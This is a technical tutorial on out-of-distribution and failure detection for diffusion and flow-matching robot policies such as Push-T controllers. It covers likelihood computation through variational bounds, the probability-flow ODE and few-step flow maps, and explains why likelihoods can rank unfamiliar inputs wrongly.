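# Out-of-distribution detection for diffusion policies and other iterative generative models

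## How diffusion policies generate actions and what detectors need from them

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising, while a machine-learning model is in use, that an input or output differs from the data the model learned from. Much of the research developed around image classifiers, networks that turn a picture into a label in a single pass. Robotics also needs OOD detection, because many robots now learn by imitating recorded human demonstrations, and their behaviour becomes hard to predict in situations the demonstrations did not cover. An early alarm gives an operator the chance to stop the robot before it knocks something over.

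A diffusion policy is a robot controller that generates actions by denoising random noise, conditioned on what the robot observes. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu et al., 2023) adapted the technique from image generation to robot control. It reported an average relative improvement of 46.9% in success rate over the best earlier methods on simulated manipulation tasks.

Detectors built for classifiers do not transfer easily to diffusion policies. In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) built a failure monitor for these policies and wrote that the "computationally intensive, iterative nature" of denoising makes it challenging to apply existing OOD detectors directly. Their example is a detector that estimates uncertainty about a network's weights from curvature. Agia's doctoral thesis, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026),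 repeats the sentence word for word. The sentence gives a reason for a design choice, but the 2024 experiments did not test it because they did not include the cited method. It also combines two problems: the network runs many times for every decision, and none of those runs returns the quantity that a detector expects. The amount of computation has fallen a good deal since 2024, but the second problem has not changed.

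### From observation to action chunk

Our running example is Push-T, a common test for these policies. A robot pushes a T-shaped block across a surface until the block covers a T-shaped target. The robot touches the block with a round tip that moves in a plane, so each action is two numbers.

In Chi and colleagues' image-based version, the policy takes the last two observations, each with a small camera image and the position of the tip. An encoder, here a standard convolutional network, compresses them into a vector called the observation embedding. The encoder runs once per decision, regardless of how many denoising steps follow.

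The policy then draws 32 random numbers from a Gaussian distribution. They have the shape of an action chunk, the short sequence of future actions that the policy generates at once: 16 actions of two numbers each. At this point the chunk is pure noise. A second network, the denoiser, receives the noisy chunk $A^k$, the observation embedding $O$ and the step number $k$, and outputs an estimate $\varepsilon_\theta$ of the noise that the chunk contains. The policy subtracts part of that estimate, adds a little fresh noise and repeats:

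$$A^{k-1} = \alpha\left(A^{k} - \gamma\,\varepsilon_\theta(O, A^{k}, k) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)\right)$$

A fixed schedule sets $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and $\sigma$ at each step so that the noise level (how far the chunk is from clean data) keeps falling. After 100 denoising steps, the 32 numbers are a usable plan. The robot carries out the first eight actions, drops the other eight, observes the scene again and starts over from new noise. A rollout, one complete attempt at the task, lasts at most 300 actions in simulation, so it takes up to 38 chunks, or 38 encoder runs and 3,800 denoiser runs.

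Generating actions in chunks keeps the motion consistent. From many positions the tip can go round the block on the left or on the right, and human demonstrators do both. A controller that chose every action separately could switch between the two routes and jitter. A diffusion policy tends to settle on one side within a rollout, and which side it takes depends partly on the random numbers. The policy can therefore produce different correct actions from the same position, so a detector that treats variety as a warning sign can raise false alarms.

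### What the training loss leaves out

Training never runs the whole chain. It takes a demonstrated chunk $A^0$, picks a step $k$ at random, mixes in a matching amount of noise $\varepsilon$ and penalises the denoiser for the error in its estimate. In the form that Agia and colleagues give, with $O$ for the observation, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left\lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta\!\left(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}\,A^0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\,\varepsilon,\; O,\; k\right)\right\rVert^2\right]$$

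where $\bar\alpha_k$ lies near 1 when the chunk is almost clean and near 0 when it is almost pure noise. The expectation runs over demonstrations, steps and noise draws. Even for one demonstration, then, the loss is an average over many noisy copies. A classifier has one loss for one labelled image and one gradient with respect to its weights. Anyone who wants the corresponding gradient from a diffusion policy has to decide which noise levels to include and how many draws to average.

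The loss also explains why the policy does not provide a probability density. Suppose the density of a chunk, given the observation, has the form $p(A \mid O) = e^{-E(A,O)}/Z(O)$, where $E$ is an energy that is low for likely actions and $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing $Z$ would require integrating over every possible chunk. The gradient of $\log p$ with respect to the actions does not involve $Z$, and the denoiser learns this gradient at each noise level, with its sign reversed and up to a scale factor. Chi and colleagues consider avoiding $Z$ an advantage, because methods that have to estimate it train unstably.

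A density-based detector needs the value of the log-density, but the denoiser supplies only its gradient, the direction in which a chunk would become more probable. Agia and colleagues describe the same obstacle in terms of the sampling process, where computing the density of a finished chunk requires integrating over all the intermediate noisy chunks that could have led to it. Some methods recover a likelihood, but they require extra computation.

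### Flow matching and the shorter chain

Most large robot policies of 2025 and 2026 use a modified form of the procedure above. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) write that the field has "largely converged" on one design for generalist policies (single networks that perform many tasks). In this design, a large pretrained vision-language or video model, called the backbone, processes the observation, and a smaller network generates the actions by flow matching.

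Flow matching replaces the random denoising process with a deterministic one. Training draws a straight line from a noise sample $\varepsilon$ to a demonstrated chunk $A$,

$$A^\tau = (1-\tau)\,\varepsilon + \tau A, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1,$$

and the network $v_\theta$ learns the velocity along that line, which is $A - \varepsilon$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FM}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left\lVert v_\theta(A^\tau, \tau, O) - (A - \varepsilon)\right\rVert^2\right]$$

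This is essentially the loss that *ScaleVLA* (2026) gives for its action generator. The learned function is called the velocity field. To generate a chunk, the policy draws noise and follows the field in small straight steps of length $\delta$, so that $A^{\tau+\delta} = A^\tau + \delta\, v_\theta(A^\tau, \tau, O)$. The policy adds no more noise during these steps, so the starting noise and the observation together determine the result.

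Papers use different conventions for the direction of time and the sign of the velocity, which matters for any detector that uses the velocity field. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) reverses time, with noise at $\tau = 1$ and clean actions at $\tau = 0$. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024), which introduced an influential early policy of this type, gives the training target as $\varepsilon - A$, although its sampling rule moves from noise towards data and needs $A - \varepsilon$.

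The chain is much shorter than it used to be. All the policies that Agia and colleagues monitored in 2024 used 100 denoising steps. Black and colleagues use 10 to produce chunks of 50 actions, *ACG* (2025) uses 16, and both *FLARE* (2025) and *ScaleVLA* use four. Flow matching is not the only reason, since Chi and colleagues had already switched to a faster sampler on physical robots. They used 10 steps there according to their main text and 16 according to their appendix, and kept 100 for simulation. They measured a delay of 0.1 seconds at 10 steps on a consumer graphics card.

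A detector that adds one network evaluation per denoising step therefore adds 4 to 16 evaluations on these newer policies, instead of 100. In the policy of Black and colleagues, only the part that handles actions runs at every step, and it has about 300 million of the model's 3.3 billion parameters. The policy stores the results of processing the observation and reuses them, so computation is a much weaker objection to detectors that need only a few extra evaluations. The objection about the form of the output still applies, because evaluating a velocity field four times gives four directions and no density.

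### What each kind of detector reads

A detector computes an anomaly score for an input or output, with higher scores meaning less familiar, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Monitoring a robot is more complicated because a rollout contains many decisions. Agia and colleagues compute a score each time the policy generates a chunk, keep a running total, and raise an alarm once the total passes a threshold. They set this threshold from successful rollouts using conformal prediction, a statistical calibration method that bounds the rate of false alarms. They apply the same procedure to nearly every detector they compare, so those detectors differ only in the anomaly score.

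Class confidence is the simplest source of an anomaly score. A classifier outputs a probability for each label, and a low value for the most probable label suggests an unfamiliar image. A diffusion policy doesn't output such probabilities. On Push-T, the denoiser returns 32 real numbers that estimate noise, and the finished action chunk is one draw from a distribution whose probabilities the network never computes explicitly. Class confidence still applies to some earlier generalist policies, which chose actions from a fixed set of discrete tokens. For a diffusion policy, the nearest substitute is the spread among several sampled chunks. The analogy is weak because a classifier that gives two labels equal probability is uncertain, whereas a policy that goes left half the time and right half the time may be correct on every attempt.

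Density-based detectors flag anything that has a low probability under a model of the training data. For a classifier, that model is usually a separate one fitted to the training images or to the classifier's internal features. A diffusion policy already models a distribution, but it is the distribution of actions given an observation. Chi and colleagues chose this conditional form so that the policy would not have to model observations. As a result, even an exact likelihood for an action chunk would not directly measure how unusual the camera image is.

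A detector based on distance in feature space needs less from the model. It takes the activation vector from a late layer and measures its distance from the vectors that familiar data produce. A classifier produces one such vector per pass, and so does the encoder of a diffusion policy, which computes the observation embedding before denoising begins. The 2024 remark hardly applies to distances between observation embeddings, and Agia and colleagues themselves ran three detectors of this kind as baselines. The denoiser's internal activations, however, change at every step and with every noise draw, so the generated action has no single feature vector.

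Detectors based on weight uncertainty try to measure epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing training data rather than real variety in the correct answers. Many settings of a network's weights fit the training data about equally well. Their outputs tend to agree on inputs that resemble the data and differ elsewhere, so disagreement can serve as an anomaly score. A detector can estimate this disagreement by comparing several trained networks, switching off random units at run time, or using gradients to approximate the range of plausible weights.

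An ensemble of five classifiers needs five forward passes per input, whereas five diffusion policies need 500 denoiser passes to generate one Push-T chunk each, at 100 steps per chunk. Agia and colleagues decided against training several policies because of the computation required. At four steps per chunk, the same comparison takes 20 passes, which is one reason ensembles have become practical again. At any number of steps, though, the chunks differ because of the random noise as well as the weights, and separating the two effects remains a problem.

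### Unfamiliar observation, unusual action, failed rollout

Work on robot monitoring often conflates three questions: whether the observation is unfamiliar, whether the generated action is unusual, and whether the rollout will fail. The answers can differ, and a detector that does well on one question may be useless for another.

In a simulated task called Close Box, two robot arms close a box by folding in its three lids. Agia and colleagues changed the scale of the box beyond the range in the demonstrations, and the policy still succeeded in 41% of rollouts. Their three feature-distance detectors, one using the policy's own encoder and two using image networks trained on other data, raised an alarm in every rollout, whether it failed or succeeded. The detectors correctly flagged the box as unfamiliar each time, but they were useless for predicting failure because they did not distinguish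 boxes the policy could handle from boxes it could not.

A detector can also miss failures on familiar inputs. With boxes of familiar size, the policy failed in 9% of rollouts, and the detector based on the policy's own encoder caught only a quarter of those failures. The evidence for this is weaker, because there were few failures and the detectors based on the two other image networks caught all of them.

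On Push-T, where the researchers changed the block's size and proportions, feature distance predicted failure well. Agia and colleagues attribute this to unfamiliar states and failure happening to coincide in that task. Römer and colleagues say more generally that, for modern generalist policies, a shift in the observations is not by itself a reliable sign of impending failure. The Close Box result supports this view. It also suggests that false alarms will become a bigger problem as policies improve, because a policy that generalises better succeeds more often in unfamiliar scenes, where the detector can still raise an alarm.

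An action chunk can be improbable given the demonstrations and still do the job, for instance when the robot recovers from a slip that no demonstrator ever made. The more dangerous case is a failure in which the actions look normal. In another simulated task, Cover Object, two arms carry a cloth to an object and drape it over the object. When the object was outside the region covered by the demonstrations, the policy usually failed by letting go of the cloth too early. It did so smoothly, without the jerks and reversals that would have revealed the error. Recognising such a failure requires knowing where the object is and what the task requires, which a detector can't learn from the actions alone.

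Agia and colleagues count a rollout as failed if the task is incomplete when time runs out. In their version of Push-T, the block must overlap more than 90% of the target within 300 steps. Typical failures end with the block on the target but in the wrong orientation, which looks close to success. This definition also ignores how the robot reached the outcome, so a robot that closed a box but damaged its lids would still count as successful. When they set thresholds using simulated rollouts, they manually removed those that succeeded with unacceptable behaviour, such as jittery motion. But in a test labelled only by outcome, an alarm during such a rollout counts as a false alarm.

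### Measuring a detector

Detectors are usually scored on whole rollouts, with failure as the positive case. The true positive rate is the share of failed rollouts in which the detector raises an alarm at any point. The true negative rate is the share of successful rollouts in which it raises no alarm, and the false positive rate is one minus the true negative rate. In a successful Push-T rollout with 38 decisions, a single alarm is enough to make the whole rollout a false positive.

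Detection time is the average time of the first alarm in failed rollouts. It shows whether warnings come before the damage is done, but it isn't enough to judge a detector, because one that raises an alarm in every rollout can also be fast. On the rescaled boxes, the detector that used the policy's own encoder did raise an alarm in every rollout. Its first alarm came after 1.6 seconds on average in a task with a 24-second limit, by far the fastest result in the comparison.

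Accuracy, the share of all rollouts that a detector classifies correctly, is misleading when failures and successes are unequal in number. In Cover Object with the object out of its usual region, the policy succeeded in only 3% of rollouts, so a detector that always raises an alarm would be 97% accurate. Balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate, corrects for this and gives that detector 50%, the same as random guessing. But with a 3% success rate, the true negative rate is calculated from a handful of successful rollouts at most, so half of the balanced accuracy depends on very little data.

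These figures also come from recordings. Agia and colleagues first collected the rollouts and then ran every detector on the same recordings, which makes the comparison fair. The figures don't show how often stopping the robot at the alarm would have prevented the failure.

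## Computing the likelihood of a generated output

A density-based detector needs the log-density $\log p(A \mid O)$, which the denoiser does not supply but which can be bounded or computed afterwards. The variational bound needs only extra denoiser calls, but it differs from the true log-density by an unknown amount. The probability-flow ODE gives an exact formula, which also needs the network's derivatives.

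### Why sampling does not produce a density

At each denoising step, the policy draws a slightly cleaner chunk from a Gaussian whose mean depends on the denoiser's output. The density of that single draw is easy to write down, and multiplying the densities of all the draws gives the density of one complete path from noise to chunk. But many paths can end at the same chunk, and its density is the sum over all of them:

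$$p_\theta(A^0 \mid O) = \int p(A^K) \prod_{k=1}^{K} p_\theta(A^{k-1} \mid A^k, O)\; dA^1 \cdots dA^K$$

where $A^K$ is pure noise and $K$ is the number of denoising steps. On Push-T with 100 steps, the integral runs over 100 noisy chunks of 32 numbers, or 3,200 variables. Running the policy many times and averaging is not a practical way to estimate it. The last steps add very little noise, so a run that ends even slightly away from the chunk in question contributes almost nothing to the average, and nearly every run ends away from it.

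### The variational bound

A better set of paths comes from working backwards. The detector takes the finished chunk and adds noise to it step by step, as in training. Call this noising process $q$. Its paths all end at the right chunk by construction, and Jensen's inequality turns an average over them into a lower bound:

$$\log p_\theta(A^0 \mid O) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_q\left[\log p(A^K) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log \frac{p_\theta(A^{k-1} \mid A^k, O)}{q(A^k \mid A^{k-1})}\right]$$

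All the distributions on the right are Gaussian, so the expression reduces to a weighted sum of the denoiser's squared errors at the different noise levels, plus terms that do not depend on the network. The usual training loss contains the same errors but weights every step equally.

The bound requires at least one denoiser call per noise level. *Joint Distillation for Fast Likelihood Evaluation and Sampling in Flow-based Models* (Ai, He and colleagues, 2025) puts the total at hundreds to thousands of calls for one likelihood on image models. A Push-T chunk needs 100 calls with a single noise draw per level. The calls are independent, so a graphics card can process them together.

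The difference between the two sides of the inequality is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ:

$$\mathrm{KL}\left(q(A^{1:K} \mid A^0)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(A^{1:K} \mid A^0, O)\right)$$

The gap between the lower bound and the true log-likelihood measures how much the noising paths that start from the chunk differ from the paths by which the policy would have generated it. Computing the distribution of the generating paths requires the same integral that the bound was meant to avoid, so the size of the gap is unknown, and it can differ from chunk to chunk. A detector raises an alarm when the bound is low, but a low bound may mean either that the chunk is improbable or that the gap is large. Only a high bound is unambiguous, since it guarantees, apart from sampling error, that the chunk has a high density.

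Flow matching has a similar relation between loss and likelihood. *FlowCPO* (2026) gives an exact identity that writes the negative log-likelihood of a single sample as the sum of four terms: an entropy, a weighted flow-matching loss, a remainder, and a boundary term that vanishes as the smallest noise level goes to zero. The entropy is the same for every sample of the same size, so it cancels when a detector compares two chunks, but the remainder does not. With a suitable weighting, the remainder would be zero for a velocity field that perfectly matched the gradient of its own log-density, but a trained network is not guaranteed to match it, especially on an unfamiliar chunk.

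### The exact route through an ODE

The exact route replaces the many random paths with a single deterministic one. Diffusion training corresponds to a continuous noising process $dA = F\,dt + g\,dW$, where $F$ is a known drift, $g$ sets the strength of the noise and $W$ is Brownian motion. The density $p_t$ of the noisy chunk then obeys

$$\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial t} = -\nabla \cdot (F p_t) + \tfrac{1}{2} g^2 \nabla^2 p_t = -\nabla \cdot \left[\left(F - \tfrac{1}{2} g^2 \nabla \log p_t\right) p_t\right]$$

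The second equality uses $\nabla p_t = p_t \nabla \log p_t$. The right-hand side also describes particles that move deterministically at the velocity in the round brackets. This motion is the probability-flow ODE, and it has the same distribution as the random process at every time. The only unknown in the velocity is $\nabla \log p_t$, which the denoiser approximates as $-\varepsilon_\theta / \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}$. With an imperfect denoiser, the two distributions no longer match exactly, so the likelihood strictly applies only to the deterministic sampler. A flow-matching policy needs no conversion because it already follows an ODE.

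Following one particle along a velocity field $v$ gives the change in its log-density. Conservation of probability means that $\partial p/\partial t = -v \cdot \nabla p - p\,\nabla \cdot v$. The particle also moves, which adds $v \cdot \nabla p$ and cancels the first term. Dividing by $p$ leaves

$$\frac{d}{dt} \log p_t(A_t) = -\nabla \cdot v$$

The divergence $\nabla \cdot v$ measures how fast nearby particles spread apart. Where they crowd together, it is negative and the density rises. For a flow-matching policy, with noise at $\tau = 0$ and the finished chunk at $\tau = 1$, integration gives

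$$\log p(A \mid O) = \log \mathcal{N}(\varepsilon; 0, I) - \int_0^1 \nabla \cdot v_\theta(A^\tau, \tau, O)\, d\tau$$

To evaluate a chunk, the detector holds the observation fixed, follows the ODE backwards from the chunk to the noise $\varepsilon$ that would have produced it, and adds up the divergence along the way. If the policy generates the chunk by following the ODE, the noise is already known and the detector can add up the divergence during generation. A policy that adds fresh noise at every step does not follow the ODE's path, so its chunks need the separate backward run.

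The formula is easy to check on a one-dimensional Gaussian. Suppose the correct action is a single number with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation 0.1. The partly denoised sample then has mean $\tau\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma_\tau = \sqrt{(1-\tau)^2 + 0.01\,\tau^2}$, which falls from 1 to 0.1 as $\tau$ goes from 0 to 1. The exact velocity field is $v(x,\tau) = \mu + (\sigma_\tau'/\sigma_\tau)(x - \tau\mu)$, where $\sigma_\tau'$ is the derivative of $\sigma_\tau$ with respect to $\tau$. Its divergence is $\sigma_\tau'/\sigma_\tau$, the derivative of $\log \sigma_\tau$, which integrates to $\log 0.1 - \log 1 = -2.30$. The path that ends at the mean starts at $x = 0$, where the standard Gaussian has log-density $-0.92$. Subtracting the integral gives $-0.92 + 2.30 = 1.38$, which agrees with the direct calculation $-\log(0.1\sqrt{2\pi}) = 1.38$.

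The log-density is positive because a density, unlike a probability, can exceed one. Expressing the same action in units ten times smaller would lower the log-density by 2.30 for every number in the chunk, so an alarm threshold is valid only for one scaling of the actions.

### Estimating the divergence

The divergence is the trace of the Jacobian $J = \partial v_\theta / \partial A$, the matrix of derivatives of every output number with respect to every input number. Automatic differentiation returns vector-Jacobian products $z^\top J$ rather than $J$ itself, and each product takes about as much compute as one forward and one backward pass through the network. Computing the exact trace requires one product for every number in the output.

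The Hutchinson estimator replaces these with products along random directions. If the entries of a random vector $z$ are independent with mean zero and variance one, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[z^\top J z\right] = \sum_{i,j} J_{ij}\, \mathbb{E}[z_i z_j] = \sum_i J_{ii} = \mathrm{tr}\, J$$

so a single product already gives an unbiased estimate, and averaging over several random vectors, called probes, reduces the noise. Cross and Ragni (2024), in *What happens to diffusion model likelihood when your model is conditional?*, point out that the resulting likelihoods carry the label "exact" to distinguish them from bounds, although in practice they are estimates.

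When the entries of $z$ are random signs, the variance of one estimate is $\sum_{i<j}(J_{ij} + J_{ji})^2$. All the error comes from the off-diagonal entries of $J$, which describe how the velocity of one number depends on another. If the numbers in a chunk were independent, one probe would be exact. But the actions in a robot's chunk form a smooth motion, so neighbouring actions depend strongly on each other and the estimate is likely to be noisy even when the chunk is small.

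The table shows the number of vector-Jacobian products needed for 25 solver steps. Each count is the number of steps multiplied by the output size for the exact trace, or by the number of probes for the estimate.

| Output | Numbers | Exact trace | 25 random probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T chunk, 16 actions of 2 numbers | 32 | 800 | 625 |
| 16 actions of 14 numbers | 224 | 5,600 | 625 |
| 32 by 32 colour image | 3,072 | 76,800 | 625 |

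Random probes reduce the work for the image by a factor of more than 100. For the Push-T chunk, they save about a fifth of the work and add noise, so there is little reason to use them. In policies with a large backbone, the products also involve only the small network that handles actions, because the derivatives are with respect to the actions and the observation is fixed.

*StAD* (Jagwani, Thorp et al., 2026) tested the estimators on an output of about this size. Its diffusion model predicts 26 measurement uncertainties for a galaxy from the galaxy's brightness at 26 wavelengths, so like a policy it learns a conditional distribution. With a single probe, the errors in log-likelihood relative to the exact trace had a standard deviation of 6.12, or a factor of about 450 in the density. Eight probes reduced the standard deviation to 2.14 but took slightly longer than the exact trace. Hutch++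 and XTrace, which are more elaborate estimators, were several times slower than the exact trace at this size.

An error of 6.12 is large compared with the differences a detector would look for. Among samples from a $d$-dimensional Gaussian, the log-density has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{d/2}$, or 3.6 for 26 dimensions. The galaxy data are not Gaussian, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the estimation error from one probe can exceed the ordinary variation in log-density between samples.

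The number of products also overstates the delay. The exact trace needed 26 products per evaluation, compared with one for a single probe, but took only 2.3 times as long, presumably because the hardware computed many of them in parallel. The solver steps still have to run one after another. Chi and colleagues' delay of 0.1 seconds for 10 denoising steps implies about a quarter of a second for 25, not counting the backward passes. Exact computation is therefore possible for a small action chunk, and the obstacles are latency and numerical error. Agia and colleagues' objection to applying existing detectors to an iterative denoiser is much stronger for images than for 32 numbers.

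StAD, the method Jagwani and colleagues propose, trains a second network to predict the divergence. Integration by parts shows that the average of $\nabla \cdot v$ over the model's distribution equals the average of $-v \cdot \nabla \log p$. The latter expression needs no Jacobian, so StAD uses it as a baseline, which the second network learns to correct for each sample. On the galaxy data, StAD was 2.1 times as fast as the exact trace and had a small bias. Its mean absolute error was 2.47, compared with 4.82 for a single probe.

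On CIFAR-10 (32 by 32 colour images), StAD ran 7.24 times as fast as a single probe. Much of the speedup came from the solver, which chooses its own step size and needed 250 network evaluations instead of 980 once the divergence had no random noise. The average likelihood hardly changed, but the spread between images shrank from 0.58 to 0.44 bits per dimension (the negative log-likelihood in bits, divided by the number of values in the image). Jagwani and colleagues count this as lower variance, but estimation noise can explain very little of the drop, since adding a second probe reduced the spread only from 0.583 to 0.580. The learned divergence therefore seems to reduce some of the real differences between images that a detector relies on.

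### Integrals that remain

Some monitors need more than an exact likelihood for a whole chunk. Agia and colleagues checked whether a policy's plan stays consistent from one chunk to the next by comparing the actions that two successive chunks propose for the same timesteps. On Push-T, the last eight actions of one chunk cover the same timesteps as the first eight of the next, so the comparison needs the distribution of those eight actions alone.

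The ODE gives the joint density of all 16. To obtain the density of the last eight, the monitor has to integrate over every possible value of the first eight:

$$p(a_{9:16} \mid O) = \int p(a_{1:16} \mid O)\; da_{1:8}$$

That is an integral over 16 numbers, and evaluating each point requires solving the ODE again. At 800 products each, 1,000 points would take 800,000 products. The next chunk needs a similar integral over its last eight actions. In a footnote, Agia and colleagues say they compare batches of sampled chunks instead because of this integral and the one over the denoising steps. Sampling makes the integral over actions trivial, because dropping the unwanted actions from each sample integrates over them.

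Latent diffusion models add an integral of a different kind. Such a model compresses each image into a smaller code $z$ with a pretrained encoder, runs diffusion on the codes, and uses a decoder to turn the result back into an image. Stable Diffusion XL, the text-to-image model that Cross and Ragni study, works this way. Its probability-flow ODE runs between noise and codes, so it yields the likelihood of a code. The likelihood of the image $x$ is

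$$p(x) = \int p(x \mid z)\, p(z)\, dz$$

which requires a probabilistic decoder and a sum over every code that could have produced the image. If the decoder is deterministic, its images fill only a thin surface within the space of all possible images and have no ordinary density there. The policy of Chi and colleagues generates actions directly and avoids this problem, but a policy that generated compressed action codes would run into it.

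### What fewer steps change

Some policies generate a chunk in four steps, but summing the divergence over the same four steps gives an inaccurate likelihood. In the Gaussian check, evaluating the divergence at the start of each of four equal steps gives a log-density of 1.04 at the mean instead of 1.38. For 32 independent numbers of this kind, the error adds up to 11. With 25 steps, the result is 1.41 and the total error falls below 1. A detector could ignore an error that was the same for every chunk, but this one depends on the width of the distribution. For a Gaussian of width 1, the four-step result is 0.25 too high instead of 0.34 too low. A policy's action distribution is narrow in some situations and broad in others, so the error would change with the observation.

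The four-step sampler also draws from a different distribution than the ODE it approximates. In the same example, its samples have a width of 0.028 instead of 0.1, and their true log-density at the mean is 2.65. Computing this log-density requires treating each step as a map $A \mapsto A + \delta v_\theta(A)$ and taking the logarithm of the determinant of $I + \delta J$, which $\delta\,\mathrm{tr}\,J$ only approximates. On a Push-T chunk, this would take 128 vector-Jacobian products and four determinants of 32 by 32 matrices. The method works only if every step is invertible, meaning that no two inputs lead to the same output.

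The same issue is more serious for generators trained specifically to use few steps. They learn a flow map, a function that jumps from one point on the ODE's path directly to a later one. *A Long-Short Flow-Map Perspective for Drifting Models* (2026) notes that the change-of-variables formula applies to such a map in principle, but that computing the determinant does not scale to high-dimensional data. For a chunk of a few dozen numbers, the determinant takes little compute, and invertibility is the larger concern. Rehman, Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues (2025) show in *FALCON* that a perfectly trained flow map is invertible, but an imperfectly trained one may not be. If several noise vectors lead to the same chunk, its density is the sum of their contributions, and applying the formula to only one of them omits the rest.

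Since 2025, several groups have tried to train models that can compute a likelihood in a few steps. Ai and colleagues' method, F2D2, adds a second output to the flow map. The first output predicts the average velocity over a jump, and the second predicts the average divergence. Adding the second output to the log-density of the starting noise gives the log-likelihood. Training still uses the Hutchinson estimator, but evaluation needs no derivatives.

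The CIFAR-10 results show how badly the naive approach fails and how much the second output helps. The reference is an ordinary flow-matching model that reaches 3.12 bits per dimension with 1,024 steps, so values closer to 3.12 are better. A correct average over images with discrete colour levels cannot be negative.

| Model | 8 steps | 4 steps | 2 steps | 1 step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flow matching | −9.93 | −24.01 | −52.85 | −111.19 |
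| MeanFlow, an existing few-step generator | −9.00 | −21.26 | −46.63 | −97.59 |
| MeanFlow with F2D2 | 2.38 | 1.34 | 1.63 | 3.51 |
| F2D2 trained from the reference model | 3.12 | 2.87 | 2.38 | 1.62 |

The last row matches the reference at eight steps, with less than a hundredth of the network evaluations. However, the accuracy is uneven. The MeanFlow version is less accurate at four steps than at eight, then overshoots at one. Evaluating data that the model did not generate is also less reliable, because the shortcut and MeanFlow versions learn only the direction from noise to data. Ai and colleagues approximate a backward jump by reversing the sign of a forward one, which is accurate only for small jumps. A detector that set its threshold on demonstrated chunks would depend on this approximation.

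A detector works on individual cases, and an average over a test set can hide errors in those. *Few-Step Boltzmann Generators via Scalable Likelihood Flow Maps* (OuYang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured both the average and the individual errors on small images of faces. With four steps, F2D2 matched the reference average of 1.75 bits per dimension to two decimals, but its mean error on single images was 0.24. The paper's own method, SCALLOP, also matched the average and halved the error to 0.12. It keeps the two outputs but trains the second against a target computed directly from the data, the noise and the velocity, without the Hutchinson estimator. If an error of 0.12 bits per number carried over at all to a 32-number chunk, it would add up to 2.7 in natural-log units. That would still be substantial compared with the Gaussian yardstick of 4.0 for 32 numbers.

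FALCON tackles invertibility directly. Its training loss includes a penalty for jumping forward, jumping back and missing the starting point:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{inv}} = \mathbb{E}\left\lVert x_s - X(X(x_s, s, t), t, s)\right\rVert^2$$

where $X(x, s, t)$ is the learned jump from time $s$ to time $t$. It then computes the full Jacobian and its determinant for each jump. Rehman and colleagues trained a separate network to undo the finished map and recovered its inputs with errors of around $10^{-4}$, comparable to models that are invertible by design. A stronger penalty improved invertibility but reduced sample quality.

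Rehman and colleagues tested FALCON on small molecules, which OuYang and colleagues describe with 66 to 189 numbers, about the size of a robot's action chunk. Reweighting the generated molecules by their likelihoods is meant to make them follow the correct physical distribution. If a model's likelihoods are poor or its samples unrepresentative, a few molecules receive nearly all the weight, and the effective sample size, the share of samples that still count after reweighting, drops. FALCON needed far fewer evaluations than the same architecture with an adaptive solver, but its effective sample size was much lower. On the smallest molecule, it reached 0.067 with four evaluations, against 0.264 with 257 for the adaptive solver. On the largest, it reached 0.060 with 16, against 0.128 with 207. Rehman and colleagues state that they cannot efficiently guarantee that the likelihoods are correct.

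SCALLOP avoids computing FALCON's Jacobians and was about 100 times as fast when generating 200,000 molecules and computing their densities. Its effective sample size was higher than standard FALCON's on the smaller molecules but lower on the largest (0.042 against 0.060). The speed advantage would matter less for a robot, which needs only one chunk or a small batch at a time. OuYang and colleagues' theoretical error bounds do not cover errors from taking few steps.

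None of these methods was tested on a robot policy in the paper that introduced it. Rehman and colleagues list robotics as future work, and Jagwani and colleagues list OOD detection. The molecule and galaxy results suggest that the methods can handle outputs of the right size, but they provide little evidence of accuracy on unfamiliar observations, because a learned divergence is a network output and can fail on the same inputs as the policy. A test on Push-T could use the exact trace with a fine solver as the reference, since computing it for an action chunk requires little enough computation to be practical.

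## Why an accurate likelihood can rank unfamiliar inputs wrongly

Thresholding the likelihood detects unfamiliar inputs reliably only if they have lower likelihoods than familiar ones. This is often false for images, and computing the likelihood more accurately does not help. Robot policies have the further problem that their likelihood is for the action, not the observation.

### Unfamiliar images with higher likelihoods

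Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) reported this failure in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained Glow, an invertible network with an exact likelihood, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. They then computed the likelihood of images from SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. The CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.46 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.39, where lower means more likely. Over the 3,072 values in an image, the difference is about 2,300 nats (natural-log units) in favour of the house numbers.

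A network trained on clothing images (FashionMNIST) likewise gave higher likelihoods to handwritten digits (MNIST) than to clothing. In both cases the whole distribution of likelihoods was shifted, so a few odd images cannot explain the result. Two other kinds of generative model behaved the same way. The effect was also present throughout training, so stopping earlier would not remove it. But a network trained on house numbers did not give higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10, so the effect ran in only one direction.

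Glow's log-likelihood, like the probability-flow ODE's, is the log-density of a noise vector plus a volume term, which measures how much the network stretches or compresses space. The house numbers had slightly lower noise densities, as detection requires, but their much higher volume term outweighed this. Nalisnick and colleagues then trained a version of Glow whose volume term was the same for every image. The house numbers still received higher likelihoods, so the volume term cannot be the whole cause.

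Diffusion models have the same problem. In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) trained one on each of four greyscale and five colour datasets, then tested each model on other datasets from the same group. When the likelihood is used as the familiarity score, the AUC is the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a lower likelihood than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a lower value means the ranking is mostly backwards. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the unfamiliar data, the AUC was 0.064. With the datasets swapped, it was 0.996.

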